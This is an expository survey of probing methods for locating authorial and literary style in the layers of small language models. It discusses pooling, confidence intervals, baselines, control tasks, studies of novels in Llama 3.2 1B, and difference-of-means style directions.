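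A direction can also perform worse when it is applied with a different pooling from the one used to fit it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted on the last token, applied them to every token and kept the highest score. This did worse than scoring only the last token in every comparison.

### Word features in ten models

The most thorough test of how much the method matters used single words. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 features of English words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. Five of the models were encoders with 304 to 570 million parameters, and five were decoders with 14 to 32 billion. The researchers obtained each word's activation in three ways: from the word alone, from the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 sentences containing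 the word.

They fitted ridge regressions on random sets of 4,000 words, then did the same with the feature values shuffled. Their main score, which they call selectivity, is the real $R^2$ minus the shuffled one. To summarise a whole curve they used its centre of mass,

$$\mathrm{COM}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}(\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta_\ell}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta_\ell$ is the selectivity at layer $\ell$ minus that of the worst layer.

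Where a feature peaked depended strongly on whether words were presented alone or in context. Words alone gave sharper, later peaks. Words in context gave flatter curves that stayed at 80 to 90% of their maximum through much of the network, and raised the median selectivity by 0.112. This choice changed the curves about as much as switching models did. Two findings held up well. The final layer never had the highest selectivity, and features such as word frequency peaked earlier than emotional and social ones. With averaging over 50 sentences, the order of the features by depth correlated at more than 0.30 between every pair of models.

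The choice of score also changed which layers came out best. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 7.4% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.7% by ordinary $R^2$. One possible reason is that the shuffled $R^2$ was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, so subtracting it raises the score most at the layers where a probe overfits most. A layer with an ordinary $R^2$ of 0.3 and a shuffled $R^2$ of −0.5 has higher selectivity than a layer with 0.5 and −0.1, although the second predicts the feature better. It is therefore worth plotting the ordinary and shuffled $R^2$ separately.

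The centre of mass is steadier than the single best layer, but a nearly flat curve also has a centre of mass close to 0.5, so that value alone doesn't show that the middle layers matter more. Tikhomirova and Wulff studied words and had no small decoders, so their order of features is only a rough guide to style in a model like Llama 3.2 1B. Their warning about method probably applies to passages too, since there are even more ways to pool a passage than a word.

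### How large a difference has to be

Suppose that the researcher tests on 600 independent excerpts and the probe at some level labels 90% of them correctly. The 95% interval is

$$0.90\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{600}}=0.90\pm0.024$$

or about plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. If level 9 has 91% and its neighbours have 90%, the peak consists of six excerpts and locates nothing.

We can compare layers better by testing their probes on the same excerpts. The difference between two probes' scores then depends only on the excerpts that one gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, if the layer 9 probe gets 546 excerpts right and the layer 6 probe gets 540, then the layer 9 probe is right on six more of the excerpts where they disagree.

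| Excerpts only level 9 gets right | Excerpts only level 6 gets right | Difference with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 20 | 1.0 ± 2.2 points |
| 8 | 2 | 1.0 ± 1.0 points |

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets would give an interval of ± 3.3 points. Pairing narrows the interval, especially when the probes rarely disagree, but even the second row is weak evidence that one probe is better. If the probes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

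Picking the best of 17 levels on the test set biases the reported accuracy upward. If every level had a true accuracy of 90% and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 92.2%. Neighbouring levels make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias. With a correlation of 0.8 between all levels, the bias would be about one point. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured the bias with 12 levels per model. For each test portion of the data, the study chose the level that did best on the other portions and compared its score with the peak. The peak was too high by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. Choosing the level on one group of documents and reporting its accuracy on another is also a good way to avoid the bias.

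Putting an interval around each layer's score doesn't solve the problem, as *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions in tool-using models, notes about its own curves. Kazei instead reported the range of layers whose accuracy was within one standard deviation of the peak. For one of the five labels, this range covered almost the whole network, so the location of the peak was uninformative.

A curve can also be flat because the task is too easy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed GPT-2 Small and BERT for social bias using two sets of texts. On the easier set, the AUC was about 1 at every layer. On the harder set, the best layer was the first or second in five of eight cases, and the last layer was never best. If a probe can distinguish two authors at every layer, the researcher should try shorter excerpts or authors with more similar styles before concluding that every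 layer carries style.

So far the 600 excerpts were independent. If they come from 20 books with 30 excerpts each, they are not, because a book with an unusual narrator may mislead the probe 30 times. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the probe's results on two excerpts from one book, and $m$ the number of excerpts per book. The variance of the accuracy then grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

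With $\rho=0.1$, this factor is 3.9. The 600 excerpts therefore give as much precision as about 154 independent ones, and the interval widens from ± 2.4 to ± 4.7 points.

A grouped bootstrap accounts for this without a value for $\rho$. The researcher draws 20 books at random from the 20 test books, allowing repeats, and computes the difference in accuracy between two levels on all their excerpts. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The method needs a fair number of books, because with few books a draw often contains only one of the two classes. This happened in 3,491 of 10,000 draws in one of *PRISM*'s tests, leaving the score undefined, and it would happen in half of the draws with one test book each by Melville and Conrad.

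### Baselines

A significant difference may still have a trivial cause. Most baselines use the same training and test documents as the probe but replace the trained model's activations with something simpler.

| Baseline | What the classifier gets | If it does as well as the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | counts of words and short word sequences | vocabulary and set phrases are enough |
| Character n-grams | counts of short character sequences | spelling, word endings and punctuation are enough |
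| Surface statistics | sentence length, punctuation rates and so on | a few countable habits are enough |
| Input embeddings | the mean of the level-0 vectors | the layers have made the style no easier to read |
| Untrained network | activations from the same design with random weights | training has made the style no easier to read |
| Shuffled labels | the real activations with labels reassigned at random | test information has leaked into training, or the probe has found nothing |

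The first three need some thought when the label is a measured feature. For example, a program that counts commas predicts the comma rate perfectly, so no probe can beat it. The useful comparisons are then with the input embeddings and the untrained network.

A probe's margin over the best baseline is more informative than its accuracy. Kazei's probe was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a question concerned something after the model's training data ended, but classifiers given only the question reached about 95%, mainly because most of the later questions named a year. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe beat the best text classifier by 7.4 points, so it used information that those classifiers could not get from the question. Probes trained on author labels need the same comparison, because names and topics can help a word-count classifier identify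 the author.

An untrained network is a stronger baseline than guessing the most common label, because its random layers scramble the word embeddings but don't erase them. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) fitted logistic probes for parts of speech to a trained GPT-2 and to one with random weights. Accuracy was 89.6% on the trained network and 38.8% on the random one, while always guessing the most common tag gave 12.6%. Much of what random layers preserve is which words occurred, and that can reveal a lot about style.

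Refitting the probes with shuffled author labels checks the procedure. If the score stays above chance, the code probably leaks information, for instance through a duplicate text. The shuffling has to move whole books, because all excerpts from a book share one author, and this limits what a small set can show. The four books in the Melville and Conrad set can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a random division has a one in three chance of matching even a perfect result. Ten books per author allow 92,378 divisions. Picking the best level also biases the real score, and the shuffled scores will have the same bias if the researcher refits all 17 probes after each shuffle and records the best score.

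But shuffling the author labels can't detect a topic confound. A probe that separates writing about the sea from writing about land will fall to chance when the labels are shuffled, just as a style probe would.

### Control tasks

Control tasks help check whether a probe has learned the task by itself, with little help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied parts of speech in ELMo, a pre-transformer language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these tags. The probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their original definition of selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

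| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network was only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorising, which is the main argument for linear probes. The best layer also depended on the score used. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise them.

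*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Li and colleagues found that the control score also depends on the model, which it should not do if it measures only the probe's own ability. Their logistic probe scored 48.8% on the control task with the trained GPT-2 and 35.8% with the random one. A low control score at some layer may therefore mean that the layer has lost information about the exact words, and we may learn little about the probe from it.

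*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises the labels needs a long description even if it is accurate.

Control tasks need a new design for whole texts. No excerpt appears in both training and test data, so a probe can't learn to predict a random label for each excerpt at any layer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used two controls for a similar problem with activations from different positions in a chain of reasoning. One gave all activations from the same position a single random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position.

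Both ideas also work for books. In the first control, the researcher assigns each book a random author and, for this test only, puts excerpts from every book in both the training and the test set. If the probe does well at level 3, it can recognise individual books there. That is a reason to distrust any result at that level from a study that had excerpts from the same book in both sets. In the second control, the researcher shuffles the authors among books on the same subject. Suppose Melville wrote four of the five sea books in the set. Four of the five will still carry his name after the shuffle, so a control probe can beat chance by detecting the sea. Only the real probe's accuracy above the control's can be due to the author.

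### When word counts match the probe

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how baselines can change the interpretation of a strong result. The probe predicted whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The models were six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a text and asked who had written it, and the probe used the last token of the prompt.

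Laubrock largely followed the steps above, standardising the activations, applying PCA and fitting a penalised logistic regression. He kept every human original together with the AI texts derived from it, so that recognising a topic could not raise the probe's score. All reported scores come from the layer two thirds of the way through the model, which avoids the bias from picking the best layer. He departed from the steps only by using all the training texts for standardisation and PCA, including those set aside for choosing the penalty. A stricter version for the chats changed the results very little on average.

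The scores are in $d'$, a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and negative values mean that the order is reversed. The median $d'$ of the probes was 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks, which corresponds to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and above 0.99. With shuffled labels the AUC was 0.50.

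To check whether these scores reflected something subtle the models had learned about AI writing, Laubrock ran four baselines on the same data splits: character n-grams, word n-grams, 14 surface statistics and the average input embedding. The word n-grams did at least as well as the probes, with a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chats (95% interval 1.44 to 2.06) and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. On the chats, the input embeddings, which no layer had processed, also did at least as well as the probes, with a $d'$ of 1.48.

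Probes could distinguish human from AI texts two thirds of the way through the models, but their scores give no evidence that the layers had made the difference easier to detect. The scores don't rule it out either, because a probe and a word counter with equal scores may fail on different texts. One could test this by giving a classifier both the layer's activations and the word counts, and checking whether it does better than with word counts alone.

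Laubrock's probes also did badly when trained on the newspaper and tested on the chats. The median $d'$ for the Gemma models was −0.46, so the probes tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Holding out topics within each set did not prevent this, because some words and habits that mark AI text in a newspaper mark human text in a chat.

The models' own answers were much worse than the probes. Many were near chance and some were clearly reversed. For example, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a $d'$ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, whereas probes on every model separated the same segments with a $d'$ of at least 1.65.

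## What layer-by-layer probes have found in small models

Researchers first probed layer by layer in BERT-era encoders, mostly for grammar and meaning. Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Insights*, summarize this work as showing that lower layers mainly represent vocabulary and higher layers sentence structure. Li found a similar pattern for word frequency by fitting a multidimensional bell curve to each layer's activations on ordinary sentences, then measuring how improbable the activations of new tokens were under it. In the lower layers, the tokens with improbable activations were mostly rare ones, and this link weakened in higher layers.

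Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation Of Lexical Stylistic Features In Language Models' Embedding Space*, looked for style directly, in word choice. From a few pairs of expressions that differ in complexity, formality or figurativeness, they derived one vector for each feature and used it to score new texts. On single words, a language model's activations did worse than fixed word vectors. Lyu and colleagues attributed this partly to anisotropy, meaning that the activations all point in much the same direction, so the differences between words are small compared with what they share. Standardising the activations partly corrected this.

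None of this shows where a small decoder represents an author's style.

### Thirteen novels in Llama 3.2 1B

The main evidence on which layers carry style comes from Sarfati and colleagues. They cut novels into chunks of 8 to 128 tokens and recorded the last token's activation after each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A chunk can end anywhere, even mid-word, as in an excerpt from George Eliot's *Silas Marner* that stops at "Wh".

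The first test compared *Silas Marner* with Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. It used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by a weighted sum much as logistic regression does, trained on activations reduced to 64 principal components. The classifier learned from 70% of the chunks and labeled the other 30%. It was more than 90% accurate with long chunks and deep layers, but much less accurate with short chunks or early layers.

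The next test used 13 novels: three by Jane Austen, two each by Herman Melville, Mark Twain, Nathaniel Hawthorne and Woolf, James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and a French novel by George Sand as an easy case. A small neural network predicted which book a 128-token chunk came from, using the language model's activation at the chunk's last token after layer 16. It was right 75% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused books by the same author.

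| Author | Books | Confusion with the author's other books | Confusion with other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | 2 | 45.6% | 3.3% |
| Woolf | 2 | 44.8% | 2.1% |
| Austen | 3 | 37.5% | 1.5% |
| Twain | 2 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| Melville | 2 | 6.6% | 2.1% |

The paper does not define these percentages exactly, but they roughly fit the overall accuracy if each is a share of all the author's excerpts. On that reading, when the probe misclassified an Austen excerpt, it chose another Austen novel 96% of the time. Choosing at random among the other 12 books would have given about 17%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe relies on patterns of vocabulary and syntax that recur across an author's books.

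Subject could explain some of this. Austen's three novels all deal with courtship among the English gentry, so a classifier that relied on subject would confuse them too. Melville is a better test, because *Moby-Dick* is about whaling and *Pierre* is set on land. He published them a year apart, as Hawthorne did with his two, yet the probe rarely confused Melville's books. It must have used something that differs between them, such as subject or the first-person narrator of *Moby-Dick*. Even so, the probe assigned 6.6% of Melville's excerpts to his other book and only 2.1% to the 11 books by other people, which is the best sign in the data of something specific to the author.

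Every book supplied both training and test chunks, so the probe was never tested on a new book. The comparison of Eliot with Woolf uses only one book by each, so the label "Eliot" can't be separated from the label "*Silas Marner*". The two novels also differ in period, setting and characters' names. The larger set would allow a test on new books, for instance by training on *Moby-Dick* and *Emma* and testing on *Pierre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, but Sarfati and colleagues do not report one.

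When the Eliot and Woolf comparison was repeated on Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and SmolLM2 1.7B, excerpts were again easier to separate with long chunks and in deep layers. Long chunks and deep layers also gave very good separation in Qwen3 14B, but the excerpts came from *Pierre* and *Emma*. The results appear as heat maps without printed values, so we can't compare the best layer or peak accuracy across models. They do make it unlikely that the pattern is specific to Llama. All the replications used last tokens, and the small models were tested on the same two novels, so the doubts about book and subject remain.

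Another experiment tested how many principal components a linear probe needs to tell Eliot from Woolf. Accuracy stopped improving once the probe had about 16 of the largest. A linear probe separates two classes along a single direction, so this direction is a mixture of about 16 components, and the result doesn't mean that style has 16 dimensions. The researchers also estimated the dimension of each author's cloud of activations from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. It stayed below 20 however long the excerpts were, so longer excerpts seem to move the clouds apart without making them more complex. But subject and setting probably account for much of the variation along the largest components, so the plateau at 16 doesn't show whether the probe found style.

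### Shuffled, translated and artificial novels

To find out whether the probe needed syntax, Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the excerpts. They cut each one into blocks of tokens and put the blocks in random order. If syntax mattered, accuracy should have fallen as the blocks got smaller. It was 92% with blocks of 32 tokens, 95% with blocks of four, and 97% with single tokens. (When they shuffled the two authors with different block sizes, accuracy was between 98% and 100%, probably because the probe could also detect the degree of disorder.)

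Shuffling an excerpt's tokens leaves its word frequencies unchanged, including those of names, so vocabulary alone is enough to reach 97% for these two novels. The probe may still use syntax in ordinary text, since word order might also be sufficient on its own, but this experiment gives no evidence that it does. A word-count classifier tested on the same chunks would therefore be an important baseline, but Sarfati and colleagues do not report one.

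The translation experiment used Gustave Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, Victor Hugo's *Ninety-Three* and Émile Zola's *Germinal*, each in French and in English. The researchers trained a probe to tell Flaubert from Hugo in French, then applied it to the other pairs.

| Pair | In French | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Flaubert and Hugo | 79% | 82% |
| Flaubert and Zola | 63% | 65% |
| Hugo and Zola | 65% | 63% |

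The probe worked as well in English as in French. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the geometry of style carries over between languages. But a translator replaces nearly all of an author's function words and much of the syntax, while keeping the plot, the setting and most of the names. Some stylistic habits survive translation, such as long sentences or a liking for dialogue, but the equal accuracy more likely means that the probe learned the novels' content than their style.

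They also compared the vector from one author's average activation to another's in the two languages. The cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.5 (they report it as a distance of 0.5 to 0.6), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For random vectors with 2,048 numbers, similarities scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}}\approx 0.022$$

so 0.4 looks enormous. But the activations do not spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions. If most of the variation lies in about 16, as the plateau suggests, the standard deviation for random directions is closer to $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$, and the observed similarities are only 1.6 to 2 standard deviations from zero. The three pairs aren't independent either, because the vector from Flaubert to Zola is the sum of the vectors from Flaubert to Hugo and from Hugo to Zola.

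The best control for topic comes from Sarfati and colleagues, who had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write novels in a 19th-century style on the same six subjects: guilt, infidelity, sailing, the countryside, marriage and solitude. Linear probes on Llama 3.2 1B could distinguish the two models' writing. Llama can't have memorised the novels, because they were newly written, and the probes can't have relied on subject alone, because both models covered all six. The probes could still have relied on character names or a kind of dash that one model prefers, since chunks of the same texts seem to have been used for both training and testing. Training on five subjects and testing on the sixth would have been stricter. The experiment also covers only two chatbots, whose habits may be more uniform than a novelist's.

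### Why accuracy rises with depth

Sarfati and colleagues say that deep activations, but not early ones, encode authorship. Their curves may partly reflect how much information from the excerpt has reached the last token.

The last token starts with nothing from the rest of the excerpt and takes in more of it at each layer. Suppose that an excerpt's score along the probe's direction at layer $\ell$ is

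$$s=\pm g_\ell\,\delta+\varepsilon$$

with plus for Eliot and minus for Woolf. Here $\delta$ is the difference that the excerpt's words make, $g_\ell$ is how much of it has reached the last token, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation due to which token happens to come last, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probe's accuracy is then $\Phi(g_\ell\,\delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $\delta$ equal $\sigma$. As $g_\ell$ grows from 0.1 to 0.5 to 1.5, accuracy climbs from 54% to 69% to 93%. The curve rises steeply even though $\delta$, the difference between the authors, is the same at every layer.

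Accuracy would also rise if $\sigma$ fell, and activations do seem to lose information about their own token with depth. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, measured this in Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers. They represent a concept by the region its activations occupy,

$$\mathcal{C}=\{x:\ 1-\cos(x,a)\le s_a,\ \ n_{\text{low}}\le\|x\|\le n_{\text{high}}\}$$

where $a$ is the average direction of the concept's activations, $s_a$ is the widest deviation from it, and the other two bounds are the shortest and longest vector. They fitted each region on 50 examples and tested it on equal numbers of new examples and unrelated ones. If the unrelated examples fall inside as often as the real ones, the score is 0.5. If none do, it is 1.

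About 1,000 "lexical concepts", each a group of related tokens in different contexts, scored an average of 0.786 across all layers. The average was 0.566 for 43 categories of meaning labelled by human annotators. Both scores fell towards the later layers, the lexical score more sharply. These concepts are words, not writing styles. A falling score also doesn't mean that a linear probe would fail, because a single outlier can widen a region until it includes its neighbours. When Tang and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 20% of examples, the lexical score rose by 0.14, but the regions then missed about a third more of the new examples. Within those limits, the result fits the idea that a token's activation gradually carries less information about the token itself and more about its context.

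Mean pooling would help distinguish these explanations. If the rise only reflects information from earlier words reaching the last token, the mean-pooled curve should be high and nearly flat. If deeper layers compute something more about the author, it should still climb. Sarfati and colleagues report only last-token results. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) used mean pooling on versions of GPT-2 to distinguish sentiment, arithmetic and question-answering tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, accuracy climbed sharply after the midpoint, while in the smaller DistilGPT2 it peaked in the middle. Depth can therefore matter even with mean pooling, although this study classified tasks rather than writing styles.

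*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) also places style in the later layers, using measurements of single neurons. For each neuron, it divides the difference in average activity between two kinds of prose by the standard deviation. The largest result was 1.4, at layer 18, while layers 0 to 15 showed little difference. But 83% of the 32,768 neurons in layers 16 to 23 differed significantly, with an average effect of only about 0.1, so statistical significance means very little in this test. A layer can also carry style as a pattern across many neurons, even if no single neuron differs much.

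### An encoder read at every layer

Early layers look more useful in Alshomary and colleagues' work. They started from the authorship embedding LUAR, which uses only the last layer of a six-layer version of RoBERTa with 82.5 million parameters. Their version, MultiLUAR, uses the token embeddings and all six layers. Each of these seven levels has its own 512-number vector, and training moves the vectors of texts by the same author closer together at every level. To compare two sets of texts, the model combines the similarities from all seven levels.

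They trained both versions on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews or fan fiction, then tested each on all three. The scores below are the percentage of searches in which the right author was in the first eight results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Last layer only | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 55.4 | 51.8 |
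| Reddit | Amazon | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Amazon | Reddit | 22.7 | 26.9 |
| Amazon | Fan fiction | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 14.6 | 21.1 |
| Fan fiction | Amazon | 37.1 | 56.7 |

The last layer was usually enough for text of the kind used in training. For other kinds of text, using all layers helped in every case, most of all after training on fan fiction.

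Alshomary and colleagues then left out one level at a time when adding up the similarities. Leaving out any of levels 0 to 3 made the model trained on fan fiction worse on Reddit and Amazon text but better on fan fiction, where levels 4 to 6 mattered more. The model trained on Amazon reviews behaved similarly. For the model trained on Reddit, level 0 helped on fan fiction and Amazon reviews, and the last layer contributed most on Reddit.

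Level 0 contributes only a summary of vocabulary. When the model was trained on fan fiction without this level, its score dropped from 56.7 to 53.0 on Amazon reviews and from 21.1 to 19.4 on Reddit.

This encoder was trained to recognise authors, with a training signal at every level, so its layers may not resemble those of an ordinary language model. But it suggests a problem with the Llama result. If late layers are best at recognising authors in familiar material and early ones carry more of what transfers, a test on new chunks of the same novels will favour the late layers. The layer that best recognises Eliot in new chunks of *Silas Marner* may therefore not be the best for recognising her in *Middlemarch*.

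### Sentences from unseen novels

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, tested whether language models could identify authors from novels held out of fine-tuning. They used 81 English novels, three by each of 27 authors, and held out one per author. They fine-tuned Flan-T5 models and Llama 3 8B, a mid-size decoder-only model, to write the author's name when given a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. The largest Flan-T5 model, XL, has about 3 billion parameters, split between an encoder that reads the sentence and a decoder that writes the name.

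Both of these models named the right author more than half the time overall. All the models did worse on the unseen novels, so part of what they had learned was specific to individual books. On those novels, the two largest still scored about 6.5 times the 3.7% expected from guessing. Some recognisable style therefore carries over from book to book, even in one sentence, but far less than a score on familiar novels would suggest.

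Memory of the books was a problem for the larger model. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B could name the author of 33% of the excerpts, and of 88% of those by Charles Dickens. Flan-T5 XL could do this for only one excerpt. Llama 3 8B did better on authors with longer Wikipedia pages. Sarfati and colleagues checked for memorisation by having their models continue passages, and found that the models did not reproduce substantial parts of the novels. A model might not reproduce a passage and still be able to name its author, so it would be worth testing Llama 3.2 1B on naming authors as well.

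Hicke and Mimno found that shuffling had the opposite effect. When they put the words of the test sentences in random order, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a classifier that only counts words. The two results are compatible because the classifiers learned from different text. Sarfati and colleagues appear to have trained a new probe on shuffled excerpts, which tests whether vocabulary can be enough to tell authors apart. Hicke and Mimno trained on normal sentences and shuffled only the test sentences, which tests whether a model that learned from normal text depends on word order. Theirs did, although part of the drop may have occurred because the model had never processed such jumbled text. They also had to separate 27 authors instead of two, with much less text, so vocabulary alone was less likely to be enough.

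Hicke and Mimno's study is evidence that a model of this size can use literary style, but it doesn't show which layers carry it because they did not compare layers. In the one experiment where they looked at activations of words in context, they averaged the last four layers of the encoder.

### Surface, vocabulary, syntax and discourse

Kulumba and colleagues could read surface features at every layer in encoders. No published study seems to have done the same for comma rates or sentence length in a small decoder. Hicke and Mimno found that Flan-T5 XL was slightly less accurate at identifying authors without punctuation or capital letters, so these features do help it.

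There is more evidence about vocabulary. The shuffled excerpts show that a small decoder's last layers retain enough information about vocabulary to separate two novels, and level 0 of MultiLUAR shows that an authorship model can use vocabulary before any layer has run. Words other than function words matter too. Flan-T5 XL lost about half a percentage point more when Hicke and Mimno masked random words than when they masked the same number of function words. Among the function words, pronouns mattered most to the model. This may be partly due to content, since "she" and "her" were among the words that most distinguished the women writers, who may have written more about women.

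How an author uses a word may matter too. Flan-T5 XL recognised authors more accurately when their words had unusual activations in context (a correlation of −0.57 between accuracy and similarity to the average author). The similarity measure assigns zero to a word the author never used, so it reflects both which words authors use and how they use them. Nobody appears to have measured the choice between near-synonyms, such as "gone" and "carried off", layer by layer in a small decoder while holding the meaning fixed.

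Evidence on syntax comes mainly from tests of grammar. Alshomary and colleagues ran Holmes, a collection of more than 200 probing datasets, on the six-layer encoder before and after authorship training. Before training, layer 3 scored highest on both syntax (about 0.7) and word forms (0.5). After training, layer 3 was still best for syntax, but layer 4 was best for word forms. All scores fell, as the researchers expected because the new vectors are shorter, but syntax and word forms retained more of their scores than meaning and discourse did. The researchers take this to mean that grammar matters more than meaning and discourse for recognising authors, though they warn that probes may be unreliable. A layer that represents grammatical structure well is a plausible place to look for an author's liking for relative clauses, but no one has measured whether a small decoder has such a layer for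 authors' syntactic habits.

The evidence on discourse is the least certain. On the Holmes tests, discourse was also strongest at layer 3 before authorship training, and at levels 0 and 6 afterwards. Level 0 can't relate one sentence to another, so a probe may be able to pass some of those tests by recognising words like "because" or "however". Sarfati and colleagues mapped their novels using average activations and found that Woolf and Joyce lie apart from the others, which they connect with the two writers' use of stream of consciousness. But the Woolf novels on the map are her first two, *The Voyage Out* (1915) and *Night and Day* (1919), which are fairly conventional. Period is a simpler explanation, since both are close in date to *Ulysses* (1922) and every other book on the map is at least 30 years older. There seems to be no layer-by-layer measurement of irony, narrative distance or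 stance in a small decoder.

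## Computing a style direction and reading what it contains

The weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, but a simpler way to get one is to subtract the average activation for one set of texts from the average for another. Researchers can use the resulting vector to score new texts or add it to a model's activations to change what the model writes. The vector contains everything that differed on average between the two sets, including differences unrelated to style.

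### The difference of means

Take a set of target texts, such as winding passages, and a set of contrast texts, such as clipped ones. Pool each text's activations at one layer, and let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ be the averages of the two sets. The style direction and the score of a new text with activation $h$ are

$$v=\mu_T-\mu_C,\qquad s(h)=\frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|}$$

The score is the projection of $h$ on $v$, which measures how far the text lies along that direction. A text falls on the target side if it scores above the midpoint between the two averages.

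Three numbers per text are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the winding passages average (2, 0.5, 1) and the clipped ones (1, 0.5, 0). Then $v$ is (1, 0, 1), with length $\sqrt2$. A new text at (1.8, 1, 0.7) scores

$$\frac{1.8+0.7}{\sqrt2}\approx1.77$$

The midpoint is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which scores $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the new text falls on the winding side. The new text's second number is far above both averages but doesn't affect its score, because the two averages have the same second number.

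If every target text has a partner in the contrast set, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same $v$. Adding more pairs reduces the effect of content differences that vary randomly from pair to pair, but content differences that are the same in most pairs remain in $v$.

### Probe weights, principal components and sparse autoencoders

The difference of means ignores how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. A probe takes both into account. If the two classes scatter in the same way, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the most accurate linear classifier uses the weights

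$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T-\mu_C)$$

An invented example with two numbers shows what this changes. Style moves the first number by 1 and doesn't affect the second. Topic adds the same random amount to both numbers, with variance 1, and each number also has its own noise with variance 0.1.

| Method | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 68% |
| Probe | (1, −0.91) | 87% |
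| First principal component | (1, 0.88) | 60% |

The probe classifies texts more accurately than the difference of means because it uses the second number to subtract the effect of topic from the first. But style doesn't affect the second number, so adding the probe's direction to the activations would also change the topic. The difference of means better describes what style changes. The first principal component needs no labels, but here it mostly follows topic, which causes most of the variation.

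Sparse autoencoders offer a fourth kind of direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=\sum_j f_j\,d_j+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero, $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is the vector that the feature contributes. Training uses no labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that the encoder weights, which detect a feature, need not match $d_j$, for the same reason that the probe's weights in the example include a number that style doesn't affect. Features are useful for studying a style habit only if the autoencoder happened to learn one for that habit and that feature is labelled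 correctly.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared all these methods in *AxBench*, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. They measured detection by the AUC on new texts. For steering, they added the direction while the model answered an instruction, and a language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating lowers it sharply.

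| Method | Detection, layer 10 | Detection, layer 20 | Steering, layer 10 | Steering, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| First principal component | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| Autoencoder feature, existing label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training labels | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
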